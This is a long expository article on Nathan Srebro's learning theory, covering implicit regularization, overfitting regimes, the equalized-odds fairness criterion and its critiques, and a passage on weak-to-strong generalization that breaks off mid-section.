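# Nathan Srebro's learning theory of fairness and weak-to-strong generalization

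## Who Nathan Srebro is, and why trained models generalize

Nathan (Nati) Srebro is a learning theorist who uses mathematics to study when a predictor learned from examples will be accurate on new ones. He received his PhD from MIT in 2004, then worked at the University of Toronto, IBM and the Technion in Israel. He now holds the Lenore Blum chair at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) and is also a professor at the University of Chicago. According to his TTIC biography, his main contributions include work on Markov networks, the use of the nuclear norm in machine learning, fast optimization methods, the role of optimization bias in deep learning, and equalized odds, a statistical test for discrimination by a predictor.

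In 2025 he also co-authored a proof that a large model can outperform the smaller model that labelled its training data. An older question in his work underlies that result: when many predictors fit the training data perfectly, which one does training produce, and why should it do well on other data?

### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, a learner receives labeled examples, such as images of handwritten digits, each labeled with the digit it shows. It returns a predictor, which is a function from inputs to labels or numbers. The predictor's training error is its average error on those examples, and its population loss is its average error over the whole distribution of inputs. Users care about the population loss, but the learner can compute only the training error.

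Classical theory closes the gap by limiting the class of predictors the learner can choose from. The usual measure of a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they can't split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is three. The number of examples needed for learning grows roughly in proportion to this dimension, which for neural networks grows with the number of weights. The standard way to set those weights is gradient descent, which starts somewhere and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the training error fastest.

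If the class is large enough to fit any labels, the VC dimension gives no useful guarantee. Generalisation must then come from an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method favour some predictors over others that fit equally well. The bias is implicit when it comes from the training algorithm rather than an explicit penalty or constraint. For example, least-squares regression with more unknowns than equations has infinitely many exact solutions. Gradient descent from zero always ends at the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, even though the objective doesn't penalise the norm.

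*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) reports that a network can keep improving on new data after it has more units than it needs. On the classical account, it should start to do worse. The experiments used networks with a single hidden layer, trained to convergence with no explicit penalty, on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the images shrunk to 100 pixels. On MNIST, 32 hidden units, or about 3,500 weights, were enough for zero training error on 50,000 images. Adding units beyond that could only enlarge the class of functions the network could represent. Yet test error kept falling as the network grew, and it did not go back up even when the weights outnumbered the training examples.

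To rule out the possibility that larger networks were simply better at representing the true labels, the researchers trained a tiny network (4 units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and replaced every label with its output, so that any larger network could represent the labels exactly. Networks trained on 2,000 of these examples still improved as they grew beyond the size needed for zero training error. The researchers then made 5% of the labels random, so that larger networks could use their spare capacity to fit noise, and saw no significant overfitting. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent does not seem to be the cause either, since a method that used all the data at every step gave almost identical results.

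The experiments used small networks and shrunken images, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of weights controls generalization. The experiments did not show what does control it. Srebro and his coauthors guessed that it was some norm of the weights, reasoning from a simpler model. If the hidden units are linear, the network multiplies its input by a matrix W, the product of two weight matrices. Limiting the number of hidden units limits the rank of W, while limiting the size of the weights limits a norm of W. Low-norm models were already known to generalize regardless of how many units they had.

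### The matrix factorization conjecture

That norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions). The matrix's rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. For a positive semidefinite matrix, which is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, the nuclear norm equals the sum of the diagonal entries.

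In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth, Srebro and colleagues studied how to recover such a matrix X from far fewer linear measurements than it has entries. The standard example is matrix completion, where each measurement reveals one entry. Gradient descent on X itself, started from zero, leaves every unobserved entry at zero because the gradient for those entries is always zero. The researchers instead wrote X = UUᵀ, with U a full square matrix so that the rank was unrestricted, and ran gradient descent on U. The set of available solutions was the same, but gradient descent started near zero now filled in the missing entries well.

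Their conjecture concerns gradient flow, the idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The flow starts from any full-rank matrix multiplied by a number α and runs to its end. If the end point has a limit as α goes to zero, and that limit fits all the measurements, then the limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite matrices that fit them.

The authors proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning they can be multiplied in any order, and for a start proportional to the identity matrix. X is then always the starting matrix multiplied on both sides by the exponential of a weighted sum of the measurement matrices. The smaller the start, the larger the exponent must become for X to reach its final size, until only the directions with the largest eigenvalues of that sum remain. This condition characterizes the solution with the smallest nuclear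 norm. The formula fails when the matrices don't commute, so the authors relied on simulations for that case, including a grid search over 3-by-3 completion problems in which nearly all small-start runs came close to the minimum nuclear norm.

One of their own tables already cast some doubt on the conjecture. On a set of 100,000 film ratings, gradient descent on the factors reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, above the minimum possible value of 8,391. Its test error was also lower than that of the minimum-norm solution, 0.263 against 0.288. They noted that such gaps in their simulations could come from starting values that were not small enough or from numerical error, or that the conjecture might need weakening.

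Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, pointed out that much of the supporting evidence could not distinguish the conjecture from its rivals. When many entries are observed, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm is also the one with the lowest rank. So they completed 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 from few entries, where the two differ. Compared with the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, gradient descent's solution had a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a continuous measure of how many singular values contribute substantially. A smaller initialization moved the two-factor model further toward low rank, which counts against the objection that the initialization had been too large.

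They also derived a mechanism based on how fast the singular values of W change during training. If W is a product of N matrices, then under an equal pull from the training error each singular value σ moves at a speed proportional to σ^(2−2/N). With N = 1, large and small values move equally fast. With N = 2, a singular value of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than a value of 1, and with N = 3 about 460 times more slowly. So when N is 2 or more, large values grow and fit the data while small ones are still near zero.

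A two-by-two example shows that training can bring a matrix closer to low rank while its norm grows without bound. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, took the matrix with rows (w, 1) and (1, 0), where w is the one unobserved entry. Its nuclear norm is √(w² + 4), which is smallest at w = 0. Its rank is always 2, but as w grows, the second singular value shrinks toward zero, so the matrix gets closer to rank 1. Razin and Cohen proved that the determinant of the learned matrix never changes sign during gradient flow. Under common random starts, it is positive with probability one half. The determinant is w times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the two off-diagonal entries. As training drives the bottom-right entry to 0 and that product to 1, a positive determinant can stay positive only if w goes to infinity, which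 makes every norm of the matrix go to infinity too.

Strictly, this does not contradict the conjecture, which applies only where a limit exists. But it counts against the idea behind the conjecture, and the problem remains even when w does not have to go to infinity. If the observed 0 is changed to 0.01, a run with a positive determinant can reach zero error only if w is at least 100, although a solution with nuclear norm 2 is available.

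Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) gave the actual refutation in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. Their counterexample is a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix whose six observed entries each equal 1 or a large number R. For R = 100, one completion has rank 2 and nuclear norm 400, and another has rank 1 and nuclear norm 20,002. Gradient flow from an infinitesimal initialization converges to the rank-1 completion, whose nuclear norm is about fifty times the minimum.

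Li and colleagues explain this by showing that gradient flow follows a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. Near zero, the direction in which the error falls fastest grows exponentially faster than all others, so the matrix is at first almost exactly of rank 1. Training stops if it reaches a rank-1 matrix that fits the data. Otherwise it stalls, a second direction begins to grow, and the process repeats at rank 2. The simplest case is a fully observed matrix with eigenvalues 2 and 1. An eigenvalue μ appears at about time log(1/α)/(2μ), so from a start of α = 10⁻⁶ the larger one appears at about 3.5 and the smaller at about 6.9. Li and colleagues proved the first phase under mild conditions, but their argument for later phases needs further technical assumptions.

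So the conjecture is false in general. The theorem for commuting measurements still holds, and so does the prediction when there is enough data for the smallest-norm and lowest-rank solutions to coincide. The broader claim also holds, and is in some ways stronger. Training from a small initialization favours simple matrices even though nothing in the objective requires it, but this simplicity is closer to low rank than to a small value of any norm, and it depends on the path that training takes.

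### Large and small starting weights

Diagonal matrices commute, so the proven case covers them. Their nuclear norm is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020), Woodworth, Gunasekar, Srebro and colleagues used a model of this kind to work out the bias for every initial weight size. The model is linear regression with each coefficient written as βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², trained by gradient flow on u and v. All the weights start at α, so β starts at zero.

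Because the derivative of uᵢ² is 2uᵢ, each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, that is, exponentially, and vᵢ follows the opposite exponent to uᵢ. Training therefore ends at βᵢ = 2α² sinh(zᵢ), where z is some weighted sum of the training inputs. If α is large, a small z suffices. For small z the function sinh(z) is nearly z itself, so β is nearly a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the only exact solution of that form is the one with the smallest L2 norm (the ordinary Euclidean length). If α is tiny, z has to be large. There sinh grows exponentially, the largest coordinates of z swamp the rest, and β approaches the solution with the smallest L1 norm, which typically has few non-zero coefficients. In between, training minimizes an explicit function that passes smoothly from one norm to the other:

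Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

A single training example shows the effect. Let the input be (2, 1) and the label 2, so that any β with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits exactly. Of these solutions, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest L2 norm and (1, 0) has the smallest L1 norm. With the same data, model and algorithm, the formula gives about (0.80, 0.39) for α = 1, (0.95, 0.10) for α = 0.1, and (0.995, 0.010) for α = 0.01.

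Woodworth and colleagues call the large-start case the kernel regime. The weights move so little relative to their size that the network acts as a linear model on fixed features, as a kernel method does. The small-start case is the rich regime, in which the features change to suit the data. The regime can determine whether learning works. If only r of d coefficients are non-zero, the L1 solution needs on the order of r·log d examples, while the L2 solution needs on the order of d. With 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, the L1 solution needs about 35 examples and the L2 solution about 1,000, ignoring constants.

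Training in the rich regime is slow in this model because getting close to the L1 solution requires an exponentially small α, which puts the starting point near zero, where the gradient vanishes. In deeper models, where the coefficients are differences of cubes or higher powers, a polynomially small α is enough. The exact formulas apply only to the linear model, but in the authors' experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard starting values were near the boundary between the regimes, which they interpret as a compromise between good generalization and manageable training.

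### Fitting noisy labels exactly

Unlike the labels considered so far, real ones contain mistakes, and a model with zero training error, called an interpolator, has fitted those mistakes too. This overfitting is benign if the population loss approaches the Bayes error as the number of examples grows. The Bayes error is the lowest error any predictor could achieve given the noise. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) added a category between benign and catastrophic overfitting. In tempered overfitting, the loss settles above the Bayes error by a bounded amount that depends on the noise.

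The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is a classical example of tempered overfitting. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) cites the known result that its error is at most twice the Bayes error in the limit of infinite data. If 5% of binary labels are flipped at random and the true label varies smoothly with the input, the rule disagrees with a fresh noisy label whenever exactly one of the copied and fresh labels is flipped. This happens 9.5% of the time, compared with a Bayes error of 5%.

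Benign overfitting is easier to understand through a method that achieves it, the Nadaraya-Watson interpolator. It predicts a weighted average of all training labels, with weights that fall off as a power of distance. At a training point, that point's own label has infinite weight, so the prediction equals the label even if it is wrong. Elsewhere, the prediction averages many labels, so the wrong ones can have little effect. The overfitting is benign only if the power equals the input dimension.

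*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) puts the same point in terms of information. Every interpolator must store all the noise in its training labels. With 5% of binary labels flipped, that is about 0.29 bits per example for both benign and tempered learners. These learners differ in how much of the stored noise affects predictions at new inputs.

Mallinar and colleagues found that deep networks used in practice tend to be tempered. The 5% experiment of Neyshabur and colleagues therefore shows less than it seemed to, since a small, bounded increase in error would be easy to miss at that noise level. Later theory is consistent with this. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that nearly all benign-overfitting results for neural networks require inputs with many more dimensions than there are training examples, which is often unrealistic. *Deep lifts* (2026)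 derives an error bound for networks that fit corrupted labels, and part of that bound grows in proportion to the share of corrupted labels and cannot be removed with more data. A learner can also avoid fitting the noise by early stopping, which means ending training before the fit is exact. Early stopping also produces the student's gain in Srebro's 2025 proof.

Srebro's papers since 2021 listed on ML Anthology cover many subjects, but in several he tries to determine which category of overfitting a given learner belongs to. With Frei, Vardi and Bartlett (2023), he derived benign overfitting for linear classifiers and a simple kind of two-layer network from the conditions for maximizing the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training points. With Harel and colleagues (2024), he proved tempered overfitting both for the smallest network that fits the data and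 for a typical one, drawn at random from those that fit. Other papers from 2024 cover kernel regression and networks with a single input variable. In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) studied learners that need not fit every label. Such a learner weighs the length of a predictor's description against the length of a list of its mistakes, and they quantified the overfitting as the balance between the two shifts.

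## Equalized odds and equal opportunity: a test for discrimination

A predictor's population loss is an average over everyone, so it can be low even if the predictor does badly on a small group. For example, a lender's model might predict repayment accurately for most applicants but poorly for a minority. Creditworthy members of that minority could then be denied loans more often than other creditworthy people. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two statistical tests for such disparities and a way to correct predictors that fail them.

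Let Y be the true outcome (1 if an applicant would repay, 0 if not), Ŷ the prediction, and G the protected attribute, such as race or sex. A predictor satisfies equalized odds if, both for y = 1 and for y = 0,

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = g) is the same for every group g.

With y = 1 this probability is the true positive rate, and with y = 0 it is the false positive rate. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only that the true positive rates match. In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Equalized odds extends this to people who would default. Both tests assume that people with the same outcome have an equal claim to the same decision.

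The definition also covers more than two outcomes or groups. Every group must then have the same confusion matrix, the table of how often each true outcome receives each prediction. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that the literature has no consistent names for the weaker versions in that setting.

### Ignoring the attribute, or equalizing acceptance rates

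Withholding the protected attribute from the predictor would be simpler, but Hardt and colleagues object that other features often reveal it. Leaving it out can also hurt people. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) used data from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The score doesn't use sex, and women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who used the same cutoff for both sexes would detain some women while releasing riskier men.

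Demographic parity requires the rate of positive predictions, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = g), to be the same for every group. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections that build on earlier work by Dwork and others. First, parity permits unfair treatment. A lender can choose carefully in one group and at random in another, as long as the acceptance rates match, and this can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on one group. Second, parity can rule out perfect prediction. If 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay, a lender that approved exactly those people would violate parity. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group.

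### Correcting a finished predictor

Hardt and colleagues propose a post-processing correction, so the predictor needs no retraining. For a yes-or-no predictor, the correction has two settings per group: the probability of accepting someone the predictor marked positive, and the probability of accepting someone it marked negative.

Each policy for a group can be plotted as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Accepting nobody gives (0, 0), and accepting everybody gives (1, 1). Following the predictor gives a third point, and reversing every prediction gives a fourth, with each rate subtracted from 1. Random mixtures of these four policies reach exactly the points in the parallelogram with these corners. Equalized odds requires the same point for every group, so that point must lie where all the groups' parallelograms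 overlap. The expected loss is linear in the mixing probabilities, so a linear program finds the point with the lowest loss.

Suppose groups A and B are equally large and half of each is positive. The predictor's false and true positive rates are (0.1, 0.8) in A and (0.3, 0.7) in B. B's parallelogram lies entirely inside A's, and the point in it with the lowest error is (0.3, 0.7). B therefore stays where it is and A moves to join it. If the correction accepts a share p of A's predicted positives and a share q of its predicted negatives, then

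0.1p + 0.9q = 0.3 and 0.8p + 0.2q = 0.7,

which gives p = 81.4% and q = 24.3%. Equal opportunity needs only matching true positive rates, so it is enough to accept 87.5% of A's predicted positives and none of its predicted negatives.

| Rule | A's false and true positive rates | B's false and true positive rates | A's error | B's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 10%, 80% | 30%, 70% | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |
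| Equal opportunity | 8.75%, 70% | 30%, 70% | 19.4% | 30% | 24.7% |
| Equalized odds | 30%, 70% | 30%, 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Many predictors produce a score, which the user turns into a decision with a threshold. Each group's ROC curve shows its true and false positive rates as the threshold changes. Under equalized odds, the best possible trade-off is the lowest of the groups' curves at each false positive rate, so the group with the least accurate predictions limits the trade-off for every group. Achieving this trade-off can require two thresholds per group, with random acceptance for scores between them. Equal opportunity needs only one threshold per group.

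Hardt and colleagues proved that this procedure does as well as any fair predictor that uses all the features, provided the score is Bayes-optimal, meaning it equals the true probability of a positive outcome given everything known about the person. To see why, suppose a fair predictor receives the features of a random person with the same score and group in place of each person's own. The score contains all the information the features give about the outcome, so this replacement doesn't change the joint statistics of outcome, prediction and group. Error and fairness stay the same, but the predictor now depends only on score and group. For an imperfect score, the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the largest gap between its distribution and the optimal score's within any combination of group and outcome, so a gap of 0.01 adds at most about 0.028.

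### Does the correction only make one group worse off?

In the worked example, equalized odds doubles A's error and changes nothing for B. The corrected predictor accepts 70 of every 100 people in A with a positive outcome, instead of 80. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down, because the better-served group is made worse off without directly benefiting the other group.

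For equalized odds, the complaint is correct in this example. A's original point lies outside B's parallelogram, so no post-processing can raise B to it. Equal opportunity, however, can be met by accepting all of B's predicted positives and a third of its predicted negatives, which would raise B's true positive rate to 80% and leave A unchanged. The average error would be 25.8% instead of 24.7%, and B's false positive rate would rise to 53%. Under equal opportunity, levelling down here results from minimizing total error, and a decision maker who accepts slightly more error can avoid it.

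Hardt and colleagues reply that the decision maker should bear the loss from poor predictions, because it can invest in better ones and the poorly classified group cannot. Suppose better data moved B to (0.2, 0.75), which cuts its error to 22.5%. With no fairness rule, the average error would fall by 3.75 points. Under equalized odds it would fall by 7.5 points, from 30% to 22.5%. If B were only a tenth of the population, the gain without the rule would shrink to 0.75 points, but under equalized odds it would still be 7.5. Under equalized odds, improving the predictions for A alone would gain nothing. The rule therefore gives the decision maker an added incentive to improve predictions for B, especially when B is small. But B benefits only if better data exists and the decision maker pays for it, and until then the rule makes A worse off without helping B.

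### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues applied the criteria to a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which they treated as FICO scores, the standard American measure of creditworthiness. The protected attribute was race, divided into Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. A person counted as a defaulter if they failed to pay some debt for at least 90 days within the following 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender profited from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, so accepting a defaulter cost about 4.6 times as much as refusing a non-defaulter.

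The benchmark was the profit from setting the best threshold separately for each race. A single race-blind threshold kept 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under the race-blind threshold, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than others who would not default, while under demographic parity they were more likely to qualify.

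Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much profit as equal opportunity because the scores were most accurate for white people and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. It also made lending more conservative, so non-defaulters in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan. This is worse than in the worked example, where B lost nothing. The profit figures are illustrative because the study counted default on any account. At the common cutoff score of 620, the default rate on any account is 18%, while only about 2% of new loans default.

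### Two causal stories with the same statistics

Both criteria use only the joint statistics of outcome, group and prediction. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that have different causes but identical joint statistics, so no such test can distinguish them.

In one scenario, 88% of one group and 12% of the other would repay a loan. A feature, such as past financial activity, reflects repayment plus random noise and is related to group membership only through repayment. The most accurate score adds a bonus for belonging to the first group, which looks like profiling. The best score that satisfies equalized odds uses only financial activity.

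In the other scenario, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is richer. The most accurate score is wealth itself. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender must subtract an amount from the richer group's scores, which is a kind of affirmative action.

The distributions of the outcome, the group and both scores are identical in the two situations. Any test that uses only these must give the same result for the most accurate score in both, though many people would find that score unfair only in the first. Hardt and colleagues concluded that neither passing nor failing their test proves whether a score is fair. They recommended it as a way to find problems that need investigation, and only where the outcome data is reliable.

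### When post-processing fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017), which Srebro co-authored, showed that post-processing can be far from optimal. In its counterexample, the outcome Y is a fair coin flip. The protected attribute G matches Y with probability 1 − ε, and a single feature X matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, independently of G once Y is fixed. When ε = 0.05, the yes-or-no predictor with the lowest error copies G and is wrong 5% of the time. It accepts everyone in one group and no one in the other, so within each group its output carries no information about Y. Post-processing it to satisfy equalized odds therefore gives an error of at least 50%, no better than chance. Copying X would satisfy equalized odds with an error of only 10%.

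This is consistent with the 2016 theorem, which concerns scores. In the same example the Bayes-optimal score is 0.99 or 0.68 in one group and 0.32 or 0.01 in the other, depending on X, so a separate threshold for each group recovers X exactly. The information about X is lost only when training reduces the score to a yes or no. But Woodworth and colleagues showed that a score can also lose this information if the learner is restricted to a limited class, such as linear predictors that use few features. The learner uses its limited capacity for G and drops X. Since learning from finite data requires some such restriction, they concluded that training itself must take fairness into account.

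Their procedure trains on half the data under an approximate fairness constraint, then post-processes on the other half. The accuracy guarantee depends on the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, but the fairness guarantee does not. To keep the gaps in error rates below α, the procedure needs on the order of 1/(α²P) examples, where P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. Ignoring constants, for α = 0.05 that is about 1,600 examples if P is 25% and 40,000 if P is 1%.

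The training step is usually intractable. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, matching the best fair linear predictor takes exponential time in the worst case, even if only the sign of the output has to be approximately fair. Their proof adds a second group, constructed so that a predictor with equal error rates on both groups must predict accurately on the first, which was already known to be hard.

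They therefore proposed a weaker condition, equalized correlations. For a score R it requires

cov(R, G) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, G).

The condition allows the score to correlate with the group only as much as their correlations with the outcome explain. For linear predictors this is a single linear constraint, which makes training tractable, and correcting the best linear predictor after training works as well as imposing the constraint during training. If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the condition is equivalent to equalized odds for linear predictors. Otherwise, a score can satisfy it and still have unequal error rates across groups.

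In practice the counterexamples seem to be rare, at least for tabular data. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US census, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. Earlier studies had often compared exact post-processing with methods that allowed some disparity, or used base models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt instead compared methods at the same level of disparity, and made the base models comparable by "unprocessing" them, or resetting each group's threshold for maximum accuracy. In every test, post-processing the single most accurate model matched or beat all the others.

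Their explanation is that modern methods for tabular data produce scores close to Bayes-optimal, where the 2016 theorem applies. They did not test images or text. Fairness-aware training did produce the most accurate underlying model on three of the five census tasks.

Later work has extended post-processing to other settings. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared fairness methods on synthetic data generated to protect privacy and found post-processing the most effective and reliable. The equalized-odds correction was stable across privacy levels, though another post-processing method was more consistent. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) adapts the approach to closed large language models by fitting a small classifier to estimated probabilities of group and outcome.

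### The conflict with calibration

COMPAS was at the centre of the best-known dispute over these criteria. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that its false positive rate was much higher for black defendants than for white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants marked high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups, a property known as predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together. If p is the share of a group that reoffends and PPV is the share of its high-risk members who do, then

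false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

In the data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV were 65% and the true positive rate 60% in both groups, the false positive rate would have to be 34% for black defendants and 21% for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. The argument runs as follows:

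1. The score is calibrated in each group: of the people with score s, a share s are positive. Each group's average score therefore equals its base rate p, the share of its members who are positive.
2. The average score of positive people is the same number a in both groups, and the average score of negative people is the same number b. This is the counterpart of equalized odds for scores.
3. So pa + (1 − p)b = p in each group, or p(1 − a + b) = b.
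4. The base rates differ. The equation can hold for two values of p only if b = 0 and a = 1, which is perfect prediction.

Approximate versions of the conditions also conflict unless base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This limits methods such as the one in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), which allows each rate to differ between groups by a set tolerance.

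One reply is to reject calibration as a standard of fairness. Hardt and colleagues note that a calibrated score already contains all the predictive information in the protected attribute, so calibration shows that the score uses the attribute fully, not that it protects anyone. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without calibration, the same score can mean different risks in different groups, which gives a decision maker a reason to treat people with the same score differently.

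Another reply is to calibrate the score and equalize the error rates of the decisions made from it. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 when this is possible, according to Penn and Patty's *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026). Chouldechova's equation still applies to the decisions, so if base rates differ, accepted applicants from one group will be more likely to repay than those from the other.

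Penn and Patty question whether base rates are fixed. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule partly because of how an institution will classify them. The institution first equalizes error rates by post-processing, then adjusts the penalties or rewards for each group until both groups comply at the same rate. Under mild conditions, equal error rates and predictive parity then both hold, but the same decision can carry different consequences in different groups, such as a larger fine. The model also assumes that behavior responds to incentives, which is plausible for tax compliance but much less so for a medical diagnosis.

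### Differing risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equal error rates are the wrong goal even apart from this conflict. If a decision's costs and benefits are the same for everyone, the best policy applies one risk threshold to all. For example, a society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime should detain defendants whose risk is at least 25%. Groups with different base rates have different distributions of risk, so this policy usually produces different error rates even when every risk estimate is exact. Equalizing the rates would then require treating equally risky people differently.

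In the Broward County data, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offenses. Starting from a common threshold of 25%, the way to equalize false positive rates with the least loss is to raise the threshold to 31% for black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text prints these two thresholds the other way round, which would widen the gap and does not fit its discussion.) This change holds white defendants to too strict a standard and, if offenders mostly harm people in their own community, exposes black communities to more crime. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, the later journal version (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), generalizes the point, arguing that criteria of this type typically lead to strongly Pareto-dominated policies, meaning that an available alternative serves the decision maker's goals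 better.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the argument about incentives. In the same data, the scores ranked black defendants by risk slightly more accurately than they ranked white defendants, yet the false positive rate for black defendants was much higher. Worse information about black defendants therefore did not cause the gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel could even close the gap by blurring the scores for black defendants until those scores were barely better than chance. The blurred scores would pass a test of false positive rates alone but fail equalized odds, because they also catch fewer of the people who do reoffend. Still, unequal error rates are weak evidence that a decision maker has neglected one group's data.

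The case for a single threshold also has weaknesses. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the social harm of a decision may differ between groups, for example if detaining black defendants does more harm, and that this could justify separate thresholds. Their figures also count arrests, which can be a misleading measure of how often each group offends, though equalized odds depends on the same data.

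The main disagreement is about which people to compare. A single threshold treats people alike if they look equally risky to the decision maker, while equalized odds compares people who go on to have the same outcome. The difference matters most when the decision maker knows little about one group, whether or not by choice. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by neighborhood, ignoring income and credit history, in order to refuse creditworthy minority applicants. The bank's scores can still be calibrated, and it can apply one threshold to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel would require the bank to use the best estimates it can obtain, but an outsider who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell whether it does. Equalized odds would flag this bank, but it could also flag an honest one whose estimates were as good as the available data allowed.

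## How a student can outperform the weaker model that taught it

Equalized odds is only as reliable as its outcome data, and training similarly depends on its labels. For hard tasks, the only available labels may come from a supervisor who is often wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem because people may eventually have to supervise machines more capable than themselves. They used GPT-2, a small language model, as the teacher in place of the human supervisor, and GPT-4, a much larger one, as the student in place of the more capable machine. They fine-tuned the teacher (trained it further) on a task's true labels and then had it label new examples. The student learned the task from those labels alone and still outperformed the teacher. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalization.

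They measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR). In terms of loss,

PGR = (teacher's loss − student's loss) / (teacher's loss − ceiling),

where the ceiling is the loss the same student would reach with true labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student only matches its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes cost the student nothing. According to Wu and Sahai's *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025), GPT-4 recovered most of the gap on standard language benchmarks. It struggled on chess puzzles and on reward modelling, which means predicting the responses people prefer. Sometimes the student simply learned to imitate its teacher's mistakes.

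GPT-4 is larger than GPT-2 and had better pretraining, so the experiment can't show which advantage matters. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which Srebro co-authored, gives a proof that isolates the effect of size.

### A small teacher and a wide student

In this paper, both models are random feature networks. These have two layers, and the first is random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. The student has many more units than the teacher, but they are drawn from the same distribution, so its features are no better suited to the task than the teacher's.

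The teacher learns from the true labels with unlimited data and reaches the lowest loss its units allow, so its errors come only from having too few units. The student starts with all output weights at zero and follows gradient flow on the teacher's labels alone. In the theory, the student is infinitely wide. Loss is the average squared error, scaled so that always predicting zero gives a loss of 1.

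A student this wide can represent the teacher exactly, and with enough training it will copy every mistake. Any gain must therefore come from early stopping. With only the output weights in training, the network is in the kernel regime, and its prediction at time t has an exact formula:

f_t = Σ (1 − e^(−λₖt)) ⟨f_teacher, eₖ⟩ eₖ.

The eₖ are fixed, mutually perpendicular directions in the space of functions, and ⟨f_teacher, eₖ⟩ is the teacher's component along eₖ. The student's component starts at zero and approaches the teacher's at rate λₖ. If the units are linear, each eₖ corresponds to a direction in the input space, and λₖ is the input's variance in that direction.

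Suppose the student learns two directions at speeds 1 and 0.01, and the target is (1, 0). The teacher has a single unit, which mixes the two directions in the ratio 3 to 1, so its best approximation is (0.9, 0.3), with a loss of 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. At t = 7, the student has learned almost all of the teacher's first component but only 7% of the second, which puts it at about (0.90, 0.02), with a loss of about 0.011. By t = 100, it has learned much of the teacher's error, and its loss is 0.046. If training never stops, its loss rises toward the teacher's 0.10.

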